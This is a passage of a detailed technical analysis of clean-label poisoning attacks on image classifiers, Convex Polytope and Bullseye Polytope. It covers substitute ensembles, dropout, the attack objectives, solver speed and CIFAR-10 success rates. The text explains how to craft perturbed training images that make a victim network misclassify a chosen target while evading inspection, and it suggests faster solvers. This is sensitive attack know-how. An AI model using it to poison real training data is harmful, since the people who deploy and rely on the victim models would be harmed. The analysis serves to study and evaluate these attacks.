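The problem as a whole is non-convex, mainly because φ is a deep network whose features depend nonlinearly on the pixels. It would be non-convex even if φ were linear, because the objective multiplies the weights by the features and the optimiser can change both. For example, if the target is at 1 on a line, one poison is fixed at 0, and another is at $p$ with weight $c$, the weighted average is $cp$. The pairs $c=1$, $p=1$ and $c=0.25$, $p=4$ both match the target exactly. If the loss were convex, every point between these two solutions would also match it, but at the halfway point, $c=0.625$ and $p=2.5$, the average is 1.56.

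Goldstein and colleagues say that forward-backward splitting often works well on non-convex problems but is not guaranteed to find the global minimum or even converge. The result also depends on the starting point, and they advise capping the number of iterations. The same warnings apply to the image step, which is also a gradient step followed by a projection. Zhu and colleagues' poisons are therefore the best that one run found starting from five particular ship images. If an attack fails, better poisons may still exist within the same budget.

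Even a perfect solution on all the substitutes would carry no guarantee over to the victim's feature space.

### Why many substitutes should help

The usual argument treats the substitutes as a random sample. Imagine all the networks that the victim might plausibly be using, and let $F(x)$ be the average loss of a set of poisons $x$ over all of them. The attacker can only compute $\hat F(x)$, the average over $m$ networks. Let $s$ be the largest gap between $F$ and $\hat F$ for any set of poisons within the budget. If $\hat x$ minimises $\hat F$ and $x^*$ minimises $F$, then

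$$F(\hat x)\;\le\;\hat F(\hat x)+s\;\le\;\hat F(x^*)+s\;\le\;F(x^*)+2s$$

So the attacker's poisons are at most $2s$ worse, on average, than the best possible ones. More substitute networks should make $s$ smaller, just as a larger poll has a smaller error.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding bound for adversarial examples in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, they also bound one contribution to the gap by a quantity that falls with the square root of the number of substitutes. An attacker with 18 networks would need 72 to halve this bound. From their theory and experiments with 54 models, they conclude that attackers do better with more substitutes and more varied ones.

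Other work on adversarial examples has produced similar results. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made with four substitute networks from mixed families generally transfer better than those made with four from a single family, such as four ResNets. In *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), success rates rise with ensemble size, but in small ensembles they vary widely with the choice of networks.

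This carries over to poisoning fairly well for the residual when the victim freezes its feature extractor, because the residual in the victim's feature space is then fixed once the poisons are made. It doesn't establish whether the victim's new classifier will fit the poisons. The inequality also assumes that the optimiser finds the minimum of $\hat F$, which the alternating scheme doesn't guarantee, and that the victim's network resembles the sampled ones. If the substitute networks are all closely related, adding more of them brings $\hat F$ closer to the average over their family, which may not include the victim's network.

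Aghakhani and colleagues write that memory and time both limit the size of the ensemble. Each added network probably also makes the poisons fit the others less well, because the same 15,360 pixel values have to work for all of them.

### The two ensembles

Zhu and colleagues used two sets of substitutes. They trained three networks of each architecture, with dropout rates of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3.

| | Larger ensemble | Smaller ensemble |
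|---|---|---|
| Architectures | SENet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt29-2x64d, DPN92, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet | SENet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt29-2x64d, DPN92 |
| Number of networks | 18 | 12 |
| Experiments | Frozen extractor, same pre-training data as the victim | Different pre-training data; end-to-end fine-tuning |
| Victims with an unseen architecture | ResNet18, DenseNet121 | ResNet18, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet |

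Aghakhani and colleagues used the same ensembles for their main tests with frozen and fine-tuned extractors. This makes the comparison between the two attacks fairer, but both papers' main results therefore depend on the same few architectures.

The eighteen networks also amount to fewer than eighteen independent samples, because they come in six groups of three and all learned from the same 48,000 images. The black-box victims resemble networks in the ensemble too. ResNet18 is a smaller relative of ResNet50 and is similar to SENet18, a residual network with an added mechanism for reweighting its channels. DenseNet121 is related to DPN92, which combines the connection patterns of ResNet and DenseNet. A black-box success in these experiments therefore shows that the poisons transfer to a new network related to those in the ensemble, which is easier than transferring to an arbitrary network.

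### Dropout as cheap variety

*Dropout* randomly switches off some of a network's neurons. People normally use it only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one neuron, but Zhu and colleagues leave it on in the substitutes while they compute the poisons.

Dropout switches off each neuron in a layer with probability $p$ and multiplies the outputs of the others by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the expected value the same. With $p = 0.25$, a neuron with an output of 4 gives 0 a quarter of the time and 5.33 otherwise, which averages 4. Each substitute is therefore a slightly different network in every round. A hundred such neurons allow $2^{100}$ combinations, about $10^{30}$, which need no extra memory because they share one set of parameters. Over 4,000 rounds, 18 substitutes provide up to 72,000 different versions.

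With dropout, poisons that rely on a quirk of a few neurons do badly whenever those neurons are off. The optimiser therefore has to find changes that work across many versions of the network, which should also help on an unseen network. But these versions are much more alike than networks trained separately, and Aghakhani and colleagues claim only that dropout gives "some of the diversification" of a larger ensemble. Dropout also makes the loss noisier, and Bullseye Polytope reduces this noise by averaging over several dropout draws.

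Zhu and colleagues' direct evidence for dropout comes from a single target, the frog image with index 2. They plotted the loss of Feature Collision and Convex Polytope on the substitute and victim networks, with and without dropout. On the victims, dropout lowered the smallest loss that Feature Collision could reach and lowered Convex Polytope's loss "significantly". The victims had been trained without dropout, so the gain didn't come from matching how they were trained.

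One target out of 50 is weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues also say that dropout increased transferability across their experiments, but they don't report success rates without it, so we can't tell how many more attacks succeeded because of it. A lower loss on the victim means a smaller relative residual, but the target's label changes only if the residual falls within the margin. A real attacker couldn't plot the victims' curves, because computing them requires the victims' feature extractors.

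### What the attacker still has to know or guess

Even a black-box attacker needs a good deal of information, most importantly the data used to train the victim's feature extractor. In the main experiments of both papers, the substitutes shared this training data with the victim. Substitutes trained on other images may arrange ships and frogs differently in feature space.

The attacker also has to guess the victim's architecture well enough to include a similar one among the substitutes. The right objective depends on which parts of the network the victim will train. The version above matches features only at the last layer before the classifier, which suits a victim with a frozen extractor. For a victim that retrains the whole network, Zhu and colleagues apply the objective at several layers.

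The target's features appear in every term of the objective, so the attacker must have the target image. In the standard experiment, the victim later classifies that exact file. The experiments also assume that the poisons reach the victim. Zhu and colleagues make them from the first five ships in the victim's 500-image fine-tuning set, and all five poisons are in the set when training begins.

Finally, the attacker has to count on the victim fitting its fine-tuning set closely enough to label the poisons as ships. The objective doesn't encourage this, because the loss falls as the weighted average of the poisons approaches the frog, even if a classifier couldn't easily tell those poisons from other frogs. In the experiments, the close fit came from the victim's training settings, which a real attacker doesn't control.

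## What does placing the target at the centre of the poisons gain?

Bullseye Polytope sets every weight to $1/k$ instead of searching for weights, so the attacker tries to put the target at the average of the poisons, not just anywhere in their hull. Aghakhani and colleagues report that this makes the attack many times faster and more likely to work on an unseen network. Much of the speed-up probably comes from removing the slow weight solver, but the higher success rate is harder to explain.

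### Why Convex Polytope leaves the target near the edge

Once the target is inside the hull, the Convex Polytope loss is zero and the optimiser stops moving the poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues argue that the target therefore tends to stay close to the hull's edge, where a small difference between the substitute models and the victim can leave it outside.

In the earlier triangle of poisons at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), a target at (2, 0.1) is just inside the lower edge. Convex Polytope's objective is met equally well by this target and by one at the average of the poisons, (1.33, 1.33). In this example, the target lies 0.5 lower in the victim's feature space, the poisons stay where they were, and the victim's classifier gives the poison class a lead of $y + 0.2$. The lead is 0.2, 0.2 and 4.2 at the three poisons, so the classifier labels all of them correctly. The first target moves to (2,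 −0.4), where the lead is −0.2, and the attack fails. The second moves to (1.33, 0.83), where the lead is 1.03, and the attack succeeds. A target that starts at the average stays inside the triangle after any shift shorter than 0.94, in any direction.

When a poison's weight is near zero, the target is almost outside the hull on the side opposite that poison. In a triangle, the target's distance from the side opposite poison $j$ is $c_j$ times that poison's distance from the side. For example, the target at (2, 0.1) needs weights of 0.475, 0.5 and 0.025. The poison at (0, 4) has the weight 0.025 and is 4 away from the lower edge, so the target is 0.025 × 4 = 0.1 away from that edge.

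Convex Polytope starts with equal weights, but Aghakhani and colleagues observed that they become skewed "from the very beginning". They attribute this to the weight step, which gives more weight to the poisons closest to the target. In one dimension, with the target at 0 and poisons at 2 and 3, the best weights are 1 for the nearer poison and 0 for the other. The image step then moves only the nearer poison, so the attack becomes Feature Collision with a single poison. Real feature spaces have many dimensions, so the weights are usually less extreme, but a poison with a large weight can still be pulled harder, move closer and so keep its large weight. Adam weakens this effect by rescaling the step for each pixel, except for a poison whose weight is zero in every network.

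The two-dimensional picture exaggerates the benefit of placing the target at the centre. The hull of five poisons has at most four dimensions, far fewer than a real feature space, so almost any shift, however small, moves the target out of the hull, even from the exact centre. If centring also helps against those shifts, the reason must be how the victim's classifier scores the poisons.

### The Bullseye Polytope objective

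In the notation of the previous section, Bullseye Polytope minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|t^{(i)}-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j^{(i)}\big\|^2}{\|t^{(i)}\|^2}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|x_p^{(j)}-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Only the pixels are left to optimise. In each round, the attack takes a gradient step on the images and clips the changes to fit the perturbation budget.

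Aghakhani and colleagues use "centre" to mean the centre of mass, or average, of the poisons, which need not be the deepest point of the hull. In the triangle, the deepest point is (1.17, 1.17), which is 1.17 from every side, while the average is 0.94 from the nearest side. But finding the deepest point requires knowing the shape of the hull, which changes from network to network, whereas the average is defined the same way in all of them.

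For any given set of poisons, the Convex Polytope loss is never larger than the Bullseye Polytope loss, because Convex Polytope allows equal weights. A perfect solution for Bullseye Polytope is therefore also perfect for Convex Polytope. Aghakhani and colleagues nevertheless hesitate to call their attack a special case, since an optimiser working on the Convex Polytope loss might never find such a solution. Centring is also harder to achieve with the same pixels, so the target may end up further from the average of the poisons than it would have been from the nearest point of a Convex Polytope hull.

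The previous section showed that Bullseye Polytope, which is Convex Polytope with equal weights, differs from ensemble Feature Collision. In feature space, Feature Collision's gradients pull each poison directly toward the target, while Bullseye Polytope's pull all the poisons in the same direction, from their average toward the target.

Suppose the target is at 0 on a line and two poisons are at 2 and 4. Feature Collision pulls the first with strength 2 and the second with strength 4, until both are at 0. Bullseye Polytope pulls both with strength 3, and they can stop at −1 and 1. The poisons stay 2 apart, and neither has to match the target's features.

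### A positive average is enough

Let $g$ again be the lead of the poison class over one rival class in the victim's classifier, and let $r$ be the gap between the target and the plain average of the poisons in the victim's feature space. Then

$$g(t)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} g(p_j)+w^\top r\;\ge\;\bar g-\|w\|\,\|r\|$$

where $\bar g$ is the average lead of the poisons. If the target is exactly at the average, the poison class beats this rival whenever $\bar g$ is positive. The victim doesn't have to label every poison correctly. If there is a gap, the attack still succeeds as long as the gap is smaller than $\bar g/\|w\|$. With several rival classes, the condition must hold for each of them.

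The corresponding bound for Convex Polytope used the smallest lead among the poisons because the attacker doesn't know which weights will best reproduce the target in the victim's feature space. The poison with the smallest lead might carry nearly all the weight. Bullseye Polytope aims for equal weights on the poisons in every feature space, so its bound can use the average lead instead.

For example, suppose the victim's leads at five poisons are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1, so it misclassifies the last one. A target at the centre has the average lead, 1.4, and still gets the label ship. But if the target is a weighted average of the poisons, with a weight of 0.8 on the misclassified one and 0.05 on each of the others, its lead is 4 × 0.05 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, and the attack fails.

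A weight of 0.8 is more extreme than Convex Polytope's usual weights. By the measure used in the next test, its average solution is about as skewed as weights of 0.55, 0.26, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.03. If the misclassified poison has the 0.55 weight, the lead is 0.35. The attack would still work, but it could tolerate a residual only a quarter as large as it could with equal weights.

Convex Polytope may also tend to put its largest weights on the wrong poisons. The poisons closest to the target are probably also close to other frogs in the victim's training set, so the victim is likely to misclassify them. This is an inference, since nobody has compared the weights with the victim's scores for each poison.

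Even if the weights had nothing to do with which poisons fail, equal weights would be the safest choice. If the leads vary independently around the same mean, each with variance $\sigma^2$, then their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_j c_j^2$. With five poisons, this is smallest when the weights are equal, at $0.2\,\sigma^2$, compared with about $0.39\,\sigma^2$ for the skewed weights in the last example.

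Some of the experimental evidence fits this account. On average, victims labelled 88.98% of the ten Bullseye poisons correctly. If their mistakes were independent, all ten would be labelled correctly in only 31% of trials, yet the attack succeeded in 57.75%. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the mistakes probably cluster on difficult targets, which would raise the 31%. In the same tests, victims labelled 85.20% of the Convex Polytope poisons correctly, so Bullseye poisons may be easier for a classifier to fit as ships, which would also raise the average lead.

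Aghakhani and colleagues also found that adding more poisons makes the attack succeed more often, although it generally doesn't lower the Bullseye loss. If the loss stays about the same, the improvement has to come from the victim's classifier. They suggest that with more poisons, the classifier is more likely to learn the poisons' features, and the poisons are more likely to outnumber the frogs close to the target.

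In an independent benchmark by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, Convex Polytope succeeded in 33% of white-box trials and Bullseye Polytope in 85%. In a white-box trial, the attacker computes the poisons on the victim's own feature extractor, so the target doesn't shift relative to the poisons afterwards. Protection against such shifts therefore can't explain the difference, but a higher average score or a better result from the optimiser could.

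### Do unequal weights work less well?

In a talk on their paper, Aghakhani and colleagues ask whether the gain comes from the "bullseye idea" or whether the simpler algorithm allows better optimisation. To find out, they ran the attack with nine other sets of fixed positive weights. All ten versions skip the weight search and differ only in where they try to put the target.

They ranked the versions by the entropy of their weights, $-\sum_j c_j\log_2 c_j$. Entropy is zero when one poison has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal, which for five poisons gives $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. Versions with higher entropy generally succeeded more often, and the pattern was clearest on victims whose architecture the attacker had not used. The weights that Convex Polytope finds settled at an average entropy of about 1.70 bits. Since $2^{1.70}$ is about 3.2, by this measure Convex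 Polytope effectively uses only about three of its five poisons.

This is good evidence that equal weights are better than other fixed weights. If the whole gain came from skipping the weight search, the skewed versions should have done just as well. It is weaker evidence about the comparison with Convex Polytope, which adapts its weights to each network. Fixed skewed weights may give most of the weight to a ship image that matches the target poorly, whereas Convex Polytope would give that image a small weight.

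The test also doesn't establish that distance from the edge is the reason. Equal weights have a head start, because averaging several ships cancels some of their individual peculiarities. If the base images' feature vectors are independent draws with mean $\mu$ and total variance $s^2$, the expected squared distance from the target to a weighted average of them is

$$\|\mu-t\|^2+s^2\sum_j c_j^2$$

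Equal weights again minimise the last term, so the optimiser starts closer to its goal and may reach a smaller residual within the same perturbation budget. The comparison of the ten versions uses success rates. Separating the explanations would also require comparing the versions' residuals on the victims' networks and the scores the victims gave the poisons.

### The kernel mean and Deep Sets arguments

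Aghakhani and colleagues also offer theoretical support for the plain average, using two ideas about representing a set of points. A *kernel mean embedding* represents a set by the average of its members' feature vectors. For certain feature maps, the whole set can be recovered from this average.

With such a feature map, the average would determine the set completely, so the poisons' average could match the target's feature vector only if every poison were identical to the target. Bullseye Polytope can work because an ordinary feature extractor is less informative, and many different sets of ship images can have the same average. The theory makes it natural to summarise the poisons by their mean, but it doesn't explain why matching that mean to a frog's feature vector should fool a classifier.

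The other argument uses the Deep Sets theorem, which Zaheer and colleagues published in 2017. By this theorem, any function of a set can be written as a function of an average over the set's members, once each member has been passed through a suitable feature map. Aghakhani and colleagues apply this to the label that the trained victim gives the target. Training shuffles the images, so the label shouldn't depend on the order of the poisons. It then depends on the poisons only through some such average.

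They acknowledge that this is "not a formal theorem statement", because the feature map that the theorem requires may not be the victim's feature extractor. They consider it a reasonable approximation, given how flexible neural networks are. However, the gap between the two maps is large. For sets of two numbers, the average of $x$ can't distinguish {−1, 1} from {−3, 3}. Telling them apart also requires the average of $x^2$. A classifier trained on one set might behave quite differently from one trained on the other. Indifference to order is also no reason to prefer equal weights, because the Convex Polytope loss doesn't change either when the poisons change places and take their weights with them.

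The way the victim trains its classifier gives a more direct reason to care about the average, though this reason isn't in the paper. Suppose the victim trains a linear classifier with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and the classifier currently gives every poison the same class probabilities. In the next training step, each poison changes the weights in proportion to its feature vector, so the total change is proportional to the average of those vectors. If that average is the target's feature vector, the five poisons have the same effect in that step as five copies of the target labelled "ship", which a clean-label attacker isn't allowed to add.

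The equivalence holds only while the probabilities are equal. Once the victim fits some poisons better than others, the badly fitted ones have more influence, and the change no longer points along the plain average. Adam also rescales each component of the step. But the argument at least concerns the network that the attacker wants to fool, and equal weights have a role in it that no other weights would have.

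### Averaging over several dropout draws

Like Convex Polytope, Bullseye Polytope leaves dropout on in the substitutes while computing the poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues found that this made the Bullseye loss fluctuate much more. Convex Polytope can offset some of the noise by adjusting its weights after every draw of dropout, but Bullseye Polytope can adjust only the pixels, and its solution changes with each draw.

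Their remedy is *multi-draw dropout*. In every round, they compute the poisons' features $R$ times in each network, switching off different neurons each time, and use the average in the loss. $R$ is three in BP-3x and five in BP-5x.

Take the neuron from the previous section, which has an output of 4 and a dropout rate of 0.25. In a single draw, its output has a standard deviation of 2.31. The average of three independent draws has a standard deviation of 1.33, and the average of five has one of 1.03. More generally, if $V$ is the total variance that dropout adds to the average of the poisons' features, then the expected squared residual with the target's features held fixed is

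$$\|\text{residual of the expected features}\|^2+\frac{V}{R}$$

More draws make the loss steadier, but they also shrink the penalty $V/R$ that discourages poisons from depending on a few particular neurons, so the best number of draws has to be found by experiment. Against victims that retrain the whole network, three draws raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over one. With a frozen extractor, going from three draws to five added less than one point on average and took 60% longer.

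### How much faster is it?

Aghakhani and colleagues timed both attacks on NVIDIA Titan RTX graphics cards, using the code that Zhu and colleagues released for Convex Polytope. The times below are averages, in minutes, for making one set of poisons for one target.

| Setting | CP | BP | BP-3x | BP-5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen extractor, 5 poisons, 4,000 iterations | 1,002 | 47 | 88 | 141 |
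| Frozen extractor, 10 poisons, 800 iterations | 603 | 7 | – | – |
| End-to-end fine-tuning, 5 poisons, 1,500 iterations | 1,180 | 15 (probably 33) | 98 | – |

In the standard experiment with 50 targets, Convex Polytope would take about 35 days on one graphics card, compared with 39 hours for Bullseye Polytope. Aghakhani and colleagues see this speedup as a benefit to defenders as well, because testing a defence requires running the attack many times.

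The reported speed-up varies, partly because it refers to different versions of the attack. With a frozen extractor, Bullseye Polytope is 21 times as fast as Convex Polytope with one draw, 11 times with three and 7 times with five. The factor of 7 appears in the talk, and the factor of 11 appears in an early version of the paper. The reported factor is 59 for a variant that aims at the average of five photographs of the same car.

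The end-to-end times appear to contain an error. The paper gives 15 minutes for Bullseye Polytope and 1,180 for Convex Polytope, and calls Convex Polytope "36x slower", but 1,180 divided by 15 is 79. The 15 is probably the wrong number, because the factor of 36 appears again in the paper's conclusion and in its early version. A factor of 36 would put Bullseye Polytope at about 33 minutes, which is a third of the 98 minutes given for three draws. If one draw took 15 minutes, three would take more than six times as long.

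Convex Polytope also becomes much slower with more poisons. Doubling their number from five to ten tripled the time per iteration, from 15 seconds to 45. Bullseye Polytope took 0.7 seconds per iteration with five poisons and 0.5 with ten, so the extra poisons added little if any time. The measurement conditions probably differed somewhat, since more poisons are unlikely to have made it faster.

Aghakhani and colleagues attribute Convex Polytope's slowdown to the number of weight problems. They say this number rises from five to ten because there is one problem for each poison. But their listing of the algorithm has one problem for each substitute network, so doubling the poisons doubles the number of weights in each problem and leaves the number of problems unchanged. The solver must therefore take longer on each problem.

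### How much of the gap is due to the weight solver?

Convex Polytope took roughly 17 hours for one target, including about 15 to find the weights. With 18 networks and 4,000 rounds, it had to solve 72,000 weight problems, each with only five unknowns, at about 0.75 seconds per problem. Bullseye Polytope completes an entire round, forward and backward through all 18 networks, in the same 0.75 seconds.

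Zhu and colleagues had expected the weight step to take much less computation than the passes through the networks. They were probably right about the amount of arithmetic, so the time must have gone into the way the solver works. Aghakhani and colleagues identify two slow operations. After every update, the solver checks whether the loss has fallen, and if it has, projects the new weights onto the probability simplex. Thousands of these tiny operations in sequence are slow on a graphics card, mainly because each has a fixed overhead.

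The early version of the Bullseye Polytope paper says that Convex Polytope's solver could be made faster, for example by checking the loss only every few steps. The paper keeps the solver unchanged to avoid lowering Convex Polytope's success rate and to keep the comparison fair. That is sensible for comparing success rates, but the running times then compare a fast attack with a slow implementation of another.

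A better solver isn't hard to design. Let $A$ again be the matrix whose columns are the poisons' feature vectors in one network. The squared residual can be written as

$$\|Ac-t\|^2=c^\top Gc-2h^\top c+\|t\|^2,\qquad G=A^\top A,\quad h=A^\top t$$

For five poisons, $G$ is a 5-by-5 matrix and $h$ has five entries. After computing these, the solver no longer uses the feature vectors, however long they are. Each update and each check of the loss takes a few dozen multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do almost instantly.

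The step size also slows the solver. It is set to one over the largest eigenvalue of $G$, which is large mainly because the poisons' feature vectors have a lot in common. Suppose the five vectors share a component of length 10, and each also has its own component of length 3, at right angles to everything else. The largest eigenvalue is then 5 × 100 + 9 = 509, but it belongs to the direction in which all the weights rise together, which is ruled out because the weights must sum to one. In the directions in which the weights can move, the eigenvalue is only 9, so each update removes less than 2% of the remaining error.

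Subtracting the poisons' average from every feature vector, including the target's, removes the common part without changing the residual, because the weights sum to one. The largest eigenvalue drops to 9, so the solver can take steps 57 times as long. In this idealised example, it would find the best weights in a single update, as long as none of them has to be zero. The example also suggests why ten poisons are slower than five. The common part contributes ten times 100 to the eigenvalue instead of five times, which cuts the step size nearly in half.

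The attacker also does not have to use this kind of solver. Fitting a vector with weights that are non-negative and sum to one is a standard problem, and *Linear least-squares over the unit simplex* (Gould, 2023) describes software for it. With five poisons, the attacker could even try all 31 choices of which weights are non-zero, solving only a small system of linear equations for each.

If computing the weights took no time, Convex Polytope would need a little under two hours for one target, based on the rounded figures that Aghakhani and colleagues give. Bullseye Polytope would then be about 2 times as fast, rather than 21, and part of the remaining difference could be due to rounding or to other inefficiencies in the code. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that most of the speed-up comes from avoiding a slow solver, which could also have been replaced with a faster one. Bullseye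 Polytope would keep one speed advantage even if Convex Polytope had a better solver, because on some victims it needs fewer iterations to match Convex Polytope's success rate.

The solver also affects the comparison of success rates. Aghakhani and colleagues didn't try multi-draw dropout with Convex Polytope because it would have taken too long, so their comparison of BP-3x with Convex Polytope changes both the weights and the number of dropout draws. For victims that retrain the whole network, BP-3x led Convex Polytope by 26.75 percentage points, and Bullseye Polytope with a single draw led it by 18.25. The 18.25-point lead is the better estimate of the effect of equal weights, because both attacks use one draw. With a faster solver, Convex Polytope could use three draws too, which might reduce the remaining 8.5-point difference.

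## How often do the attacks succeed when the victim's feature extractor is frozen?

When the victim freezes its feature extractor, five polytope poisons fool a network the attacker has never seen in a little under half of trials, assuming the attacker has the images used to train the extractor. If the attacker has none of those images, both attacks succeed in only 20–25% of trials.

### The shared experiment

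Zhu and colleagues trained both the substitute networks and the victims' feature extractors on the first 4,800 training images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They took the fine-tuning set, poisons and targets from the remaining 200 training images per class. The first 50 of these in each class formed the victim's fine-tuning set of 500. They made the poisons from the first five ships in that set, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. The targets were the 50 frogs that came after those in the fine-tuning set, and each was attacked separately with its own version of the five ships.

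Eight victims then train on each set of poisons. Six are grey-box, one for each architecture among the 18 substitutes, and two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, are black-box. Aghakhani and colleagues kept this setup for Bullseye Polytope, so both attacks use the same frog and ship images. Each victim gives 50 trials, for a total of 400.

The victim is fine-tuned on a task its extractor has already learned, since the extractor was trained to tell frogs from ships on 9,600 pictures of them. People usually fine-tune a network for a different task. Zhu and colleagues compare their set-up to fine-tuning an ImageNet model on a similar but separate dataset. It's hard to say whether the overlap between the tasks helps the attacker. A network that already separates the two classes well should make it harder to get a ship classified as a frog, but networks that learned the same classes from the same images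 probably also represent them in similar ways, which should help the poisons transfer.

Neither attack greatly reduces the victim model's accuracy on other images. Victim models still classified 91.76% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly with five Bullseye poisons, and 91.60% with ten. Someone who checked only overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

### Success rates of the three attacks

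Feature Collision's success rate never exceeded 50% on any of the eight victims, while Convex Polytope's was close to or above 50% on most of them. Aghakhani and colleagues put the average gap between the two attacks at 20 percentage points.

Aghakhani and colleagues emphasise that Bullseye Polytope leads Convex Polytope by 7.44 points for BP-3x and 8.38 points for BP-5x. These figures are averages over all iterations of the run, not differences between the finished attacks. The researchers plotted the success rate at 14 iterations, eight of them within the first 801 of 4,000. If they averaged over those 14 values, the early part of the run gets disproportionate weight. That could exaggerate the lead, because Bullseye Polytope converges faster, or understate it, because neither attack can achieve much in its first few iterations and the lead there must be near zero.

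In their talk, Aghakhani and colleagues said that a version of Bullseye Polytope seven times as fast as Convex Polytope beat it by 10 points. BP-5x is seven times as fast over the full 4,000 iterations, so 10 points is probably its lead at the end of the run.

They tabulated absolute success rates only for attacks stopped after 800 iterations. Convex Polytope succeeded in 37.25% of these trials and Bullseye Polytope in 42.5%. BP-3x reached 47.25%, presumably also after 800 iterations. If so, equal weights account for about half of BP-3x's ten-point lead over Convex Polytope, and the extra dropout draws account for the other half. Zhu and colleagues found much higher success rates for Convex Polytope on most victims, probably because they ran it for up to 4,000 iterations.

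How far can we trust differences of this size? With 50 targets and a true success rate near 50%, the standard error for one victim is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}\approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points. Two victims with measured rates of 45% and 55% could easily be equally vulnerable. Averaging over eight victims reduces the error, but by less than one might hope. It would fall to 2.5 points if all 400 trials were independent, but each set of poisons goes to all eight victims, and a frog that fools one of them may well fool the others. If the eight always agreed, the error would still be 7 points.

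Bullseye Polytope's lead of 5.25 percentage points after 800 iterations is 21 more successes in 400 trials, equivalent to fewer than three frogs out of 50. Both attacks were tested on the same frogs, so the standard errors understate the precision of the comparison, but calculating by how much would require the results for each frog. Bullseye Polytope also leads in several other tests, including one with ten poisons, but those tests mostly reuse the same frogs, so they aren't independent confirmations.

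### More poisons help, but more distortion doesn't

Aghakhani and colleagues varied the number of poisons and kept the budget at 0.1. The rates below are for Bullseye Polytope after 800 iterations, averaged over the eight victims.

| Number of poisons | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the fine-tuning set | 0.6% | 1% | 1.4% | 2% |
| Attack success rate | 28% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 57.75% |

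Each extra poison raises the success rate by less than the one before. Going from three to five poisons raised it by about 7 percentage points per poison, and going from seven to ten raised it by under 3 per poison. In a later test with 25 poisons, the success rate was 75%. Those poisons made up 5% of the fine-tuning set and about half of the ship class, since the set has only 50 ships.

Convex Polytope's success rate rose from 37.25% with five poisons to 51.25% with ten. This gain of 14 points was close to Bullseye Polytope's 15.25. Ten Convex Polytope poisons did better than five Bullseye Polytope poisons, so the number of poisons matters more than the choice between the two attacks.

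They also varied the perturbation budget, with five poisons:

| Perturbation budget ε | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 4.5% | 33% | 40.43% | 42.5% | 39.75% | 43.25% |

Raising the distortion budget above about 0.05 makes no clear difference to the success rate. The rates for budgets from 0.05 to 0.3 lie within 4 points of one another, which is well within the sampling error. Tripling the standard budget raised the success rate less than adding one poison did.

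Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the plateau to the clean frogs in the fine-tuning set. If some of them are very close to the target in the victim's feature space, altering the ships more strongly won't get the target away from them. But the Bullseye loss on the substitute networks also stops falling at budgets above 0.05, and the clean frogs can't explain that, because they don't appear in the loss. The optimiser doesn't benefit from the larger budget, possibly because noise from dropout keeps the loss above some minimum however the pixels are changed, or because 800 iterations are too few. Neither explanation has been tested.

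The plateau gives an attacker who is worried about human inspection some room to make the changes to the images harder to see, but not much. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that Bullseye Polytope adds noticeable noise at a budget of 0.1. At 0.03, or about 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale, the distortion is much less visible and the attack keeps more than three-quarters of its success rate. At 0.01 it keeps about a tenth.

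### Frogs into ships is a fairly easy case

Zhu and colleagues picked the frog and ship classes at random. To see whether the choice mattered, Aghakhani and colleagues ran BP-3x for 800 iterations on all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five target images per pair. They tested each attack against eight victims, for 40 trials per pair and 3,600 in total. The average success rate was 40.83%, below the 47.25% for the standard frog and ship pair with 50 targets.

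The poison class made a large difference. These rates, calculated from the counts for the individual pairs, each cover 360 trials:

| Poison class | Success rate | Poison class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 58% | Frog | 41% |
| Cat | 57% | Automobile | 37% |
| Ship | 51% | Bird | 36% |
| Horse | 46% | Deer | 24% |
| Dog | 41% | Airplane | 16% |

(The paper prints a total of 142 successes for automobiles, but the entries add up to 132, which is also the number that fits the overall average.)

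These scores follow no obvious pattern. Trucks and airplanes are both vehicles, and cats and deer are both animals, yet one member of each pair is near the top and the other near the bottom. The base images may be part of the reason. If the attack always used the same five images from each class, as it did with ships, a low score for airplanes might reflect those five images more than airplanes in general.

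The class of the target seems to matter less. Success rates ranged from 33% when the target was a cat to 44% when it was a deer, but each rate comes from only five target images.

Five targets are far too few to compare individual pairs, as the frog-to-ship results show. On the first five frogs, BP-3x succeeded in 35 of 40 trials (87.5%), the highest count of all 90 pairs. On all 50 frogs, it succeeded in 189 of 400 trials (47.25%). If the two counts come from the same attacks, the other 45 frogs account for 154 successes in 360 trials (43%).

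If every trial independently had a 47.25% chance of success, the probability of 35 or more successes in 40 would be less than one in a million. Some frogs must therefore be easy targets on nearly every victim, so the eight victims don't provide eight independent samples. The sampling error of the averages is probably closer to 7 percentage points than to 2.5.

In the reverse direction, ship to frog, the attack failed in all 40 trials. The five ships weren't especially resistant, since cat poisons worked on them in 24 of 40 trials, and frog poisons did succeed against automobiles in 20 trials. Aghakhani and colleagues don't comment on the ship-to-frog result, which may mean little with only five targets.

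### Why some targets resist

The success rate averages near 47%, but results for the first five frog images suggest that it differs widely from image to image. The pattern looks closer to attacks that nearly always succeed on about half the images and almost never on the rest than to attacks that succeed about half the time on every image.

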